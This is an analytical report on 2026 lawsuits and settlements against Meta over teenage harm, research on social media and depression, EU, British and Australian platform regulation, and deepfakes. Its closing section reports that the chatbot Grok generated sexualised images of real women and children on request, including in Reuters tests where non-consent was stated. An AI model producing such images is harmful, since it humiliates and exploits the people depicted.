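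The jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her problems. They did not have to find that the apps were the only cause, or even the main one. On 25 March 2026 they found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's 70% share comes to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million.

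A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating New Mexico's consumer protection law. The jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. (Instagram had an average of about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024.)

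Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. Courts have traditionally used this category for smoke, foul water and other things that harm a whole community. Meta's lawyers argued that a court can make a polluting factory stop its emissions but should not close it down. Biedscheid used the comparison against Meta in his ruling of 6 August. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

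Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a fifteen-year programme, but Biedscheid cut it to five years and reduced the amount further because other companies share responsibility.

The ruling also requires Meta to change its products. Meta must keep minors' accounts private by default, never recommend those accounts to adults who aren't already connected to them, and have a person review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. It must also stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) mentions a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, or about three hours a day, and mandatory warnings.

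Biedscheid largely adopted Meta's proposals on age checks and compulsive use. He called the age-check plan "far from ideal or sufficient", but federal privacy law restricts what a company can collect from children under 13, even to determine their age. The safeguards apply only in New Mexico, and PBS (2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing them.

### The settlement with 48 states

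The federal case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Meta settled on 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict. The agreement also ended a separate trial in Tennessee.

News reports gave different totals mainly because Texas made its own deal. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories settled for up to $17.1 billion, and that Texas's separate settlement of more than $1 billion brings the total to roughly $18 billion. New Mexico had already won its own case. Florida did not join, and its attorney general called the settlement "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The main agreement still needed court approval when the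 attorneys general announced it. Two days later, China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal judge had approved it.

Meta is certain to pay only about $12.7 billion of the $18 billion, in annual instalments over ten years (Meta, 2026). It will pay the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok both introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pay a matching amount. The agreement also settles the states' claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data before the 2016 election, so not all of the money is for harm to young users.

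Meta also agreed to change how Facebook and Instagram work for users under 18:

| Feature | New default |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night-time use | No access from midnight to 6 am, unless a parent allows it |
| Notifications | Mostly silent during school hours and from 10 pm to 7 am |
| Long sessions | Prompts after 15 minutes without a break, and at 60 and 90 minutes of total daily use |
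| Likes | Hidden |
| Beauty filters | No cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup effects |
| Autoplay | On, but teenagers can turn it off |
| Personalised feed | On, but teenagers can choose a feed without it |

The plaintiffs had objected most to autoplay and endless scrolling, but autoplay stays on unless a teenager or parent turns it off, and endless scrolling is still allowed between prompts. If YouTube and TikTok join, the night-time block will run from 10 pm to 7 am and the daily limit will fall to one hour per app, so a teenager who uses both Facebook and Instagram could still spend two hours a day on them.

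The limits also work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. It has promised better technology to detect users who give a false age, and an independent auditor will check its compliance every year for five years. The Massachusetts Attorney General gives Meta four to six months to introduce the teen protections and a year for the age checks. The first deadline, counted from the announcement, falls in late December 2026, so it's too early to tell whether teenagers will spend less time on the apps.

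### Appeals and later cases

Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), and Google has said it will appeal too. Meta also plans to appeal Biedscheid's ruling. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Source NM that this could take "months, if not years".

The states' settlement did not end the private lawsuits. Mekelburg (2026) reports in *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins* that more than 3,000 personal injury claims against social media companies were pending in August. The companies have avoided verdicts in several of the test cases by settling. The first school district due for trial, in Kentucky, settled with all of them. Its lawyers told Fortune (2026) in May that 1,200 other districts had cases waiting.

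The second Los Angeles trial, brought by two teenagers, began with jury selection on 28 October. Meta had settled with one of them days earlier and settled with the other on 30 October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports. The settlements compensate the plaintiffs but delay a higher-court ruling on whether the argument about design avoids Section 230.

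### Does social media make teenagers depressed?

Teenagers' mental health worsened as social media spread. In New Mexico, persistent sadness or hopelessness among high school students was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013. But many other things changed over those years, and teenagers may turn to their phones because they are depressed.

Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. This is a correlation of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004), so teenagers whose use is one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations below average. The study covered digital technology in general, including television, so the figure for social media alone could be higher. Jean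 Twenge, a psychologist who testified for New Mexico, has long argued that the link is stronger among girls and heavy users than on average.

Other studies come closer to isolating cause and effect. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges after 2004 to estimate its effect on students' mental health, which worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations when the site arrived. In *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?* (2024), Ferguson, a sceptic, pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

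Researchers on opposite sides have arrived at almost the same number, and much of their disagreement is about whether the effect is real and whether it matters. An average effect this small could still cause a lot of harm. Suppose symptoms of depression follow a bell curve and 10% of teenagers are above the threshold for a diagnosis. If social media raises everyone's score by 0.09 standard deviations, 11.7% will be above the threshold. Few individuals would notice the change, but among a million teenagers there would be about 17,000 more cases, and social media would account for one case in seven. The main weakness of this calculation is that the first two studies examined adults and college students using Facebook, not 13-year-olds using Instagram.

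The New Mexico court heard much larger estimates. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, calculated that 26% of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. He relied on the medical literature and a 2023 survey of the state's students, adjusting for other influences the survey recorded. Students in the survey who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it cannot show whether the heavier use or the symptoms came first, and Ward could not adjust for influences that were not measured.

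Three of Meta's experts testified that the research does not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reached a similar view in a 2023 review, which did not find enough evidence to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Biedscheid thought the experts' approach too restrictive. He preferred to weigh the studies together with Meta's own documents and testimony from doctors and schools, and he accepted Ward's figures as reasonable. The evidence is probably good enough to say that heavy use harms some teenagers, but it is too weak to support a figure as precise as 26%.

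### Did the penalties wait for proof?

The courts did not need scientists to agree before acting. The $375 million penalty was for misleading people, and a company can illegally conceal a risk even if its exact size is unknown. The Los Angeles jury decided only what had happened to one woman, and the states' settlement involved no finding.

Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. He wrote that even without percentages like Ward's, it was "highly probable" that features designed to encourage use at all hours would increase anxiety, depression and lack of sleep. His ruling also rested partly on sexual exploitation, where the link to Meta's design is more direct. According to an internal document from June 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers".

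The penalties therefore came after the evidence had satisfied a court but before researchers agreed. Acting before researchers agree is easier to defend when the company under suspicion holds much of the best data. As part of the settlement, Meta will share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, which may help to resolve the disagreement. But remedies chosen this early may target the wrong features. Nobody has yet shown, for instance, that hiding likes or limiting use to two hours a day would reduce depression.

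### The penalties and Meta's revenue

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $550 million a day. The last column shows how long the company took to bring in each sum:

| Penalty or settlement | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, Meta's share | $4.2 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New Mexico jury | $375 million | 0.19% | 16 hours |
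| New Mexico fund | $567 million | 0.28% | 1 day |
| States' settlement, certain part | $12.7 billion | 6.3% | 23 days |
| States' settlement, maximum | $18 billion | 9.0% | 33 days |

Spread over ten years, the guaranteed part of the settlement costs Meta about $1.27 billion a year, or 0.6% of one year's revenue. The states could in theory have won far more, because consumer and privacy laws allow fines of up to $20,000 per violation and Meta has millions of young users. Mekelburg reports that Meta put its maximum exposure at $1.4 trillion, while a lawyer for California put it closer to $193 billion. The guaranteed part is under 7% of California's figure, but the states avoid the risk of losing at trial or on appeal.

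On 21 October a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about their privacy (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). This was Meta's largest penalty, and it was unrelated to teenage depression. A jury had counted more than 43 million violations, compared with 75,000 in the case about young users. Meta says it will appeal this penalty too. The amounts depend so heavily on how a jury counts violations that they are a poor measure of how much harm each practice did.

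## Laws on social media in Europe, Britain and Australia

American courts dealt with Meta mostly under general laws on negligence, consumer protection and public nuisance. The European Union, Britain and Australia instead wrote new laws for online platforms. This approach can be slow, because regulators can only punish what a company does after its new duties take effect. Governments may also fail to enforce the laws, and enforcement may not help teenagers.

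### From proposal to penalty

| Stage | EU: Digital Services Act | Britain: Online Safety Act | Australia: minimum age of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official proposal | 15 December 2020 | 8 April 2019 | September 2024 |
| Passage | October 2022 | October 2023 | November 2024 |
| Duties in force | August 2023 for the first very large platforms | March 2025 for illegal content, July 2025 for children's safety | 10 December 2025 |
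| First penalty | 5 December 2025 | October 2025 | None by 31 July 2026 |
| Proposal to first penalty | 5 years | 6½ years | At least 22 months |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020. Governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on 23 April 2022, and the law was signed on 19 October (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). The largest platforms had to comply four months after the Commission designated them. It designated X, formerly Twitter, in April 2023 (Goodwin, *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA*, 2025). The first fine came 27 months after X's duties began, longer than the 22 months between the law's proposal and its signing.

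Britain's Parliament took four and a half years to pass its law, but the regulator issued a fine within seven months of the first main duties taking effect. Australia passed its age limit less than three months after the government announced it, then gave platforms a year to prepare. The regulator had not yet secured a first penalty when it reported in July 2026, so the total time for Australia is a minimum.

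These totals leave out the years before anyone proposed a law. American paediatricians had tentatively warned about "Facebook depression" almost a decade before the Commission proposed the DSA.

### How the Digital Services Act works

The DSA covers online services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. All platforms must let users report illegal content and may not use dark patterns, which are designs that mislead people into choices they didn't intend. Stricter rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population (European Parliament, *Digital Services Act*, 2022). The Commission supervises these companies itself.

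Every year, a very large platform must assess the risks its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content, election manipulation and harm to minors. It must then reduce those risks and submit to an independent audit. It must also offer a feed not based on profiling the user.

The obvious weakness is that each company assesses its own product. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the shopping site Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. The Commission had an independent organisation buy and test products from Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could choke a child.

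The Commission asked Temu for information in June 2024, opened formal proceedings that October and published preliminary findings in July 2025. It fined Temu on 28 May 2026, 19 months after opening proceedings. Temu then had three months to propose a remedy, and the Commission can impose further payments if Temu fails to comply.

A fine under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas amenaza con multa a TikTok por enganchar a menores* (2026). For Meta, that would be about $12 billion on its 2025 revenue, close to the guaranteed part of its settlement with the American states. Actual fines have been far smaller. In July 2026 the Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million over counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, the largest DSA penalty up to then, according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026).

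### The first fine, for X

The Commission opened its case against X on 18 December 2023 and fined it €120 million almost two years later. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, describes three breaches. The best known involved the blue checkmark, which Twitter had used mainly to confirm the identity of celebrities, politicians and other influential people. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, anyone could buy a checkmark for $8 a month (Chan, 2025, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*). The Commission considered this deceptive because X did not verify who was behind an account, which made it easier to impersonate or defraud people.

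The other two breaches made it harder for outsiders to investigate the platform. Large platforms must keep a public database of their advertisements, showing who paid for each one and whom it was meant to reach. X's database was slow and contained some incorrect information. X also obstructed researchers who wanted access to its public data.

X appealed its EU fine on 16 February 2026. Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases, brought by X's companies, by X.AI Holdings and by Musk. They are the first legal challenge to a DSA fine.

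On 16 July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's action plan on advertising and data access. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve the search function in its advertising database and let other software query the database directly. X will also process researchers' applications faster, give them free access to public data and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect it automatically.

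The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient a month earlier, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission clarified several points in response but still accepted the plan. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry it out, and the audit will follow. Even if X meets the deadline, outsiders will have waited more than three years from the start of the investigation for the access the law entitles them to.

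### Cases about young users

None of these fines was for making an app addictive or harming teenagers' mental health. The Commission has started several cases on those subjects, but they were only at the preliminary stage when it announced them. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's accusations and lets the company respond, so the delay before any sanction continues.

*What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram over endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. In another finding, the Commission accuses Meta of failing to keep children under 13 off its platforms and calls its risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". The Commission is also investigating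 whether Snapchat exposes minors to grooming and criminal recruitment.

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission added a preliminary finding on TikTok's main feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* criticises the feed for showing more and more videos about sadness or body image to people who interact with them. The Commission is also directly challenging endless scrolling and autoplay, which the judge in New Mexico left alone, so the European cases could eventually reach further than the American ones.

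The Commission can also close a case without a fine if the company agrees to change. It did so in a case about TikTok's advertising database on the day it fined X. This is quicker than a long dispute and may fix the problem just as well, so the number of fines is a poor measure of how much a regulator has achieved.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

The British government's *Online Harms White Paper* of April 2019 proposed giving platforms a legal duty of care towards their users and appointing a regulator to enforce it. The law received final approval on 26 October 2023, and four prime ministers held office between the two dates.

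One dispute was over content that is legal but harmful. An earlier version of the bill would have required the largest platforms to address some of this content even for adults. Critics warned that this would threaten free speech because companies would delete lawful posts as a precaution. In response, the government dropped the requirement in November 2022, which delayed the bill further. The duties to protect children remained.

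Ofcom, the communications regulator, then had to write detailed codes of practice. Since 17 March 2025 platforms have had to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Since 25 July 2025 they have also had to protect children from material such as pornography and the promotion of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services that allow such material must use effective age checks, and asking users to tick a box saying they are 18 is not enough.

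Ofcom issued its first fine under the new duties in October 2025, when it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for its risk assessment. It then fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 and the pornography company AVS Group £1 million, both for inadequate age checks. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so 4chan's fine was about 0.1% of the maximum.

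It makes sense for a new regulator to begin with cases like these, because Ofcom can easily prove that a company did not answer a letter or had no age check, whereas it would have to argue at length over whether a feed is badly designed. But these early fines show little about how Ofcom would fare against a company like Meta or TikTok. Foreign companies are also hard to punish. 4chan's lawyer said the company would not pay, and 4chan sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that Britain cannot regulate the speech of an American website. Ofcom's last resort is to ask a British court to make payment companies or internet providers cut a site off.

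### Australia's minimum age

Under Australia's law, large platforms must take reasonable steps to keep anyone under 16 from holding an account. The law applies to Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X, among others. It punishes neither children who evade the limit nor their parents. A platform that systematically fails to take these steps can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about US$34.8 million), according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

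Meta earns that much in about an hour and a half. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum, to about three hours of Meta's revenue. The EU's limit of 6% of annual revenue equals 22 days.

The law largely lets platforms choose how to check age. They can ask for a date of birth, estimate age from a photograph or accept an identity document. A team led by the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 17 before the limit took effect and again three months afterwards. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), about two-thirds of them said they had encountered an age check, most often a request for a photograph or for their age, which a child can falsify by entering an earlier birth year.

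Face scans are harder to fool, but many children never had one. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a survey by the data company Pureprofile in which only 31% of children had ever had their age checked by a face scan, and nearly half of those said the scan had put their age at over 16. Scans therefore identified only about one child in six as too young.

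In January 2026 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. But the number of children with accounts fell by much less. eSafety's survey found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March, a drop of about 200,000 among the country's roughly two million children aged 10 to 15. Many of the removed accounts were probably dormant or belonged to children who had several, and some children opened new ones. Platforms may also have removed some accounts before the first survey.

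Use fell from 85.9% to 81.5%, an even smaller drop than in account ownership. The Newcastle team and Pureprofile found similar levels of use after the ban, over 85% and 78% respectively, so the result does not depend on one survey. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that account ownership fell significantly on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok in particular.

Children in the Newcastle study got round the limit in several ways: 15–19% used a fake account, 9–29% used someone else's, and up to 11% used a private browser mode. Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not restrict. If use would otherwise have risen in every age group, the limit may have had somewhat more effect than the totals suggest. But the sample was small, with 408 people split into three age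 groups, and older teenagers may have had other reasons to spend more time online.

eSafety blames the platforms for weak age checks. In March it said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and in July those investigations were still under way. The government defended the policy by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, as iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports. Some teenagers drink despite the law, but few people think this is a reason to abolish the age limit. The comparison would be more convincing if most shops were already checking customers' ages properly.

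By June 2026, before the results were known, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had taken steps towards similar legislation, according to Xinhua. They are therefore in the first or second of the four stages, and Australia's experience suggests that the last two will be harder.

### Objections and replies

**Free expression.** ADF International, a legal group that supports X's appeal, calls the DSA an "EU censorship law" in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). US Vice President JD Vance said before the decision that the Commission wanted to punish X for "not engaging in censorship". Censorship is a poor description of the fine, since none of the three breaches concerned what users may post. The objection is stronger against the duty to assess risks such as misinformation, because a platform that fears a fine may remove lawful posts.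 The X case does not test that duty, so even a clear victory for the Commission would not settle whether the duty leads to censorship.

**Privacy.** A platform cannot identify users under 16 without also checking many adults. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Australia's law bars platforms from making a government identity document the only way to prove age, and requires them to destroy data collected for age checks once they have used it. These rules make sense, but they make platforms rely more on guessing ages from photographs, a check that children can often get past.

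Critics of Australia's ban warned that children would move to services with fewer safeguards. Pureprofile found that some had switched to YouTube Kids and Discord. Moving to YouTube Kids is arguably a success because it is made for children, but Discord lets strangers talk to each other. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that nearly 22% of children in eSafety's study were on Pinterest, and that their use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly. So far, children moving to other services looks like a smaller problem than children staying on the platforms covered by the ban.

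A less obvious kind of displacement occurs when children switch from their own account to somebody else's, or to none. The share of under-16s who used social media without their own account rose from 33.5% to 39.4%, assuming that everyone with an account used it. A child who watches YouTube without logging in may get fewer notifications and a less personalised feed, but also loses any protections tied to a teenager's account. Parents also knew less about their children's habits than before, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026).

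**American pressure.** US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine for X an attack on "all American tech platforms and the American people". On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's case in the EU's General Court. A senior department official accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" against companies outside its jurisdiction (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to protect its citizens and that it does not single out companies by nationality.

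The pressure has not stopped enforcement. The Commission fined X despite Vance's warning and has since issued preliminary findings against Meta, including one on scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The pressure may still have made the Commission more cautious. Temu and AliExpress, which have Chinese owners, received larger fines than X. But the breaches were different, and selling dangerous toys is arguably worse than running a poor advertising database, so the amounts alone do not prove that the Commission was lenient with X.

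### Has harm fallen?

It is too early to say whether the DSA works. The X decision was about transparency, and its main benefit may be to give researchers the data they need to measure harm. The cases about addictive design have not yet forced any platform to change. In Britain, the age checks of July 2025 visibly changed behaviour, partly by causing a surge in demand for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country. A fall in British visits to a pornography site therefore cannot show how many children stopped seeing pornography.

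Australia has better data, but the figures above measure accounts and use rather than wellbeing. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that most children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often in March as before the limit. With so little change in use, a large improvement in mental health would be surprising.

A rough calculation shows how small the effect might be. The share of under-16s using social media fell by 4.4 percentage points. If each child who stopped gained 0.09 standard deviations of wellbeing, about the average effect in the experiments discussed earlier, the average gain across all under-16s would be 0.044 × 0.09, or about 0.004 standard deviations. To detect a difference that small reliably, researchers would have to compare two groups of about a million children each. The two groups together would be about as large as Australia's entire population aged 10 to 15.

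This calculation leaves out children who cut down without stopping, and it assumes that one child's gain does not depend on what other children do. Supporters of age limits often dispute the second assumption, arguing that a teenager who quits Instagram while classmates stay can become lonelier, but that everyone would be better off if the whole class quit together. If they are right, the benefits could be much larger than 0.09 standard deviations per child, but they would appear only once most children had left. Australia had not yet tested that idea in March, when more than eight in ten were still using social media.

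## Deepfakes: a cloned president's voice and undressed photographs

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or voice recording of a real person made or altered with AI. Eight months after a deepfake phone call imitated President Biden's voice, an American regulator fined the man behind it. The regulator acted that quickly because it could use telephone laws already in force, whereas the EU and Britain took five years or more to get from proposing their social media laws to fining anyone under them.

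### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their votes for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. The White House said the next day that Biden had not recorded the message, and the state's attorney general announced an investigation.

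Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to clone Biden's voice with software from ElevenLabs. Kramer also made the calls appear to come from a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. He had worked for one of Biden's rivals but said he acted alone, to warn people about AI. ElevenLabs had suspended the magician's account by 26 January.

On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law restricting robocalls. It proposed a $6 million fine for Kramer in May and imposed it on 26 September. The fine was for falsifying the caller's number, which a separate law already prohibited, so it didn't depend on the AI ruling. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed in August to pay $1 million.

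New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges on 13 June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had refused to recognise it.

It isn't clear that Kramer has paid any of the $6 million. If someone refuses to pay a fine, the FCC has to ask the Justice Department to sue. The Wall Street Journal found in 2019 that the FCC had ordered $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected only $6,790. A fine formally ends the sanction lag, but Kramer may have lost little beyond his legal costs and his reputation.

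### Sexual deepfakes before Grok

A president can deny a fake recording on national television, but most people shown in sexual deepfakes have no such platform, and a denial doesn't undo the humiliation.

In the autumn of 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which software had put actresses' faces on other women's bodies. The technology site Motherboard reported on them on 11 December, and on 7 February 2018 Reddit banned the forum that had formed around him. By then many other people had the software. MrDeepfakes, a website devoted to such videos, opened that year and stayed online until May 2025.

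Nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, followed the same course. Motherboard reported on an app called DeepNude on 26 June 2019, and the app's creator withdrew it a day later, but copies kept circulating. That year the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic.

Journalists found the problem early and the first companies involved reacted within weeks, but victims still had no dependable way to get an image removed. In October 2023 a classmate made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and shared them on Snapchat. The images stayed up for nearly nine months, until a senator's office contacted the company. In January 2024 X deleted the most popular fake image of the singer Taylor Swift much sooner, after about 17 hours, but people had already viewed it more than 45 million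 times.

### The Take It Down Act

That senator, Ted Cruz, introduced the Take It Down Act with Amy Klobuchar in June 2024, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, almost seven and a half years after Motherboard's first article. Many states had passed their own laws in the meantime, but the laws varied widely.

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". A forgery counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, that the person had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act also makes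 it a crime to threaten to publish such an image, but not to make one and keep it private.

The second part of the Act took effect on 19 May 2026. Platforms where users post content must give people a way to report these images, remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The victim has to identify the image, sign the request and state in good faith that nobody consented to its publication. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

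A 48-hour deadline is a great improvement on nine months, but the fake image of Swift reached 45 million views in about a third of the time this deadline allows. The 48 hours also begin only when the victim finds the image and reports it.

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that people could use the Act to remove lawful images. The Act penalizes a platform for leaving up an image it should have removed, but protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The person who posted the image has no formal right to object, although they would in a copyright dispute. A platform with two days to handle thousands of reports will probably delete most of the reported images.

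On 20 May, the day after the removal duty began, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to a dedicated website if a platform misses the deadline. It also scheduled a December event to explain the Act to librarians (FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026)). These steps are useful preparation, but none of them is a binding penalty.

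### Grok, day by day

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. The first specific warning about Grok came well before the scandal, in May 2025, when 404 Media reported that users were replying to women's photos on X with requests to remove their clothes, and that Grok was responding with pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie.

In the last week of December 2025, X added a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok. Requests to undress women, and sometimes children, spread quickly. Grok posted the results publicly, usually under the original photo, where the woman's friends and followers could see them.

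Musk joined in on 31 December. According to Techdirt, he asked Grok to put his own head on an image of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and replied "perfect" to the result. The New York Times later counted about 300,000 Grok images on X in the nine days before that date and 4.4 million in the nine days starting on it. The new button must account for some of the increase, so the count can't show how much was due to Musk.

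On 3 January he warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing sexualised images of famous women and minors on 7 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year.

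X answered Ofcom by the deadline. It also limited Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers, though people could still generate images for free elsewhere on X and in Grok's own app. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Ofcom opened its formal investigation on 12 January.

On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" the next day but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company promised safeguards.

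The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, began investigating X and xAI, and French police searched X's offices in Paris.

Tests soon showed the limits of X's changes. In mid-January Reuters reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%), and with 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round at the end of the month. Rival chatbots refused the same requests. The reporters received these images privately, so X had done more to stop Grok from publishing such pictures than from making them.

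### How many images there were

Four groups estimated the scale of the problem from Grok's public posts:

| Source | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a Paris research group | 25 December – 1 January | Sample of 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | 24 hours on 5–6 January | Images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour |
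| The New York Times | 31 December – 8 January | Estimate from 4.4 million images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images | 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised, including 23,000 of children |

The estimates agree fairly well once we allow for their different definitions. Oh's rate is about 160,000 images a day, the newspaper's 200,000 and the Center's 273,000. The newspaper counted only women, and the Center also included men and children.

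The Center's figure for children is the best known, and people often misquote it. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center describes them as "sexualized images of children" and presents the number as an estimate. Its definition includes people in underwear or swimwear, so some of the 23,000 may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, which varies between countries.

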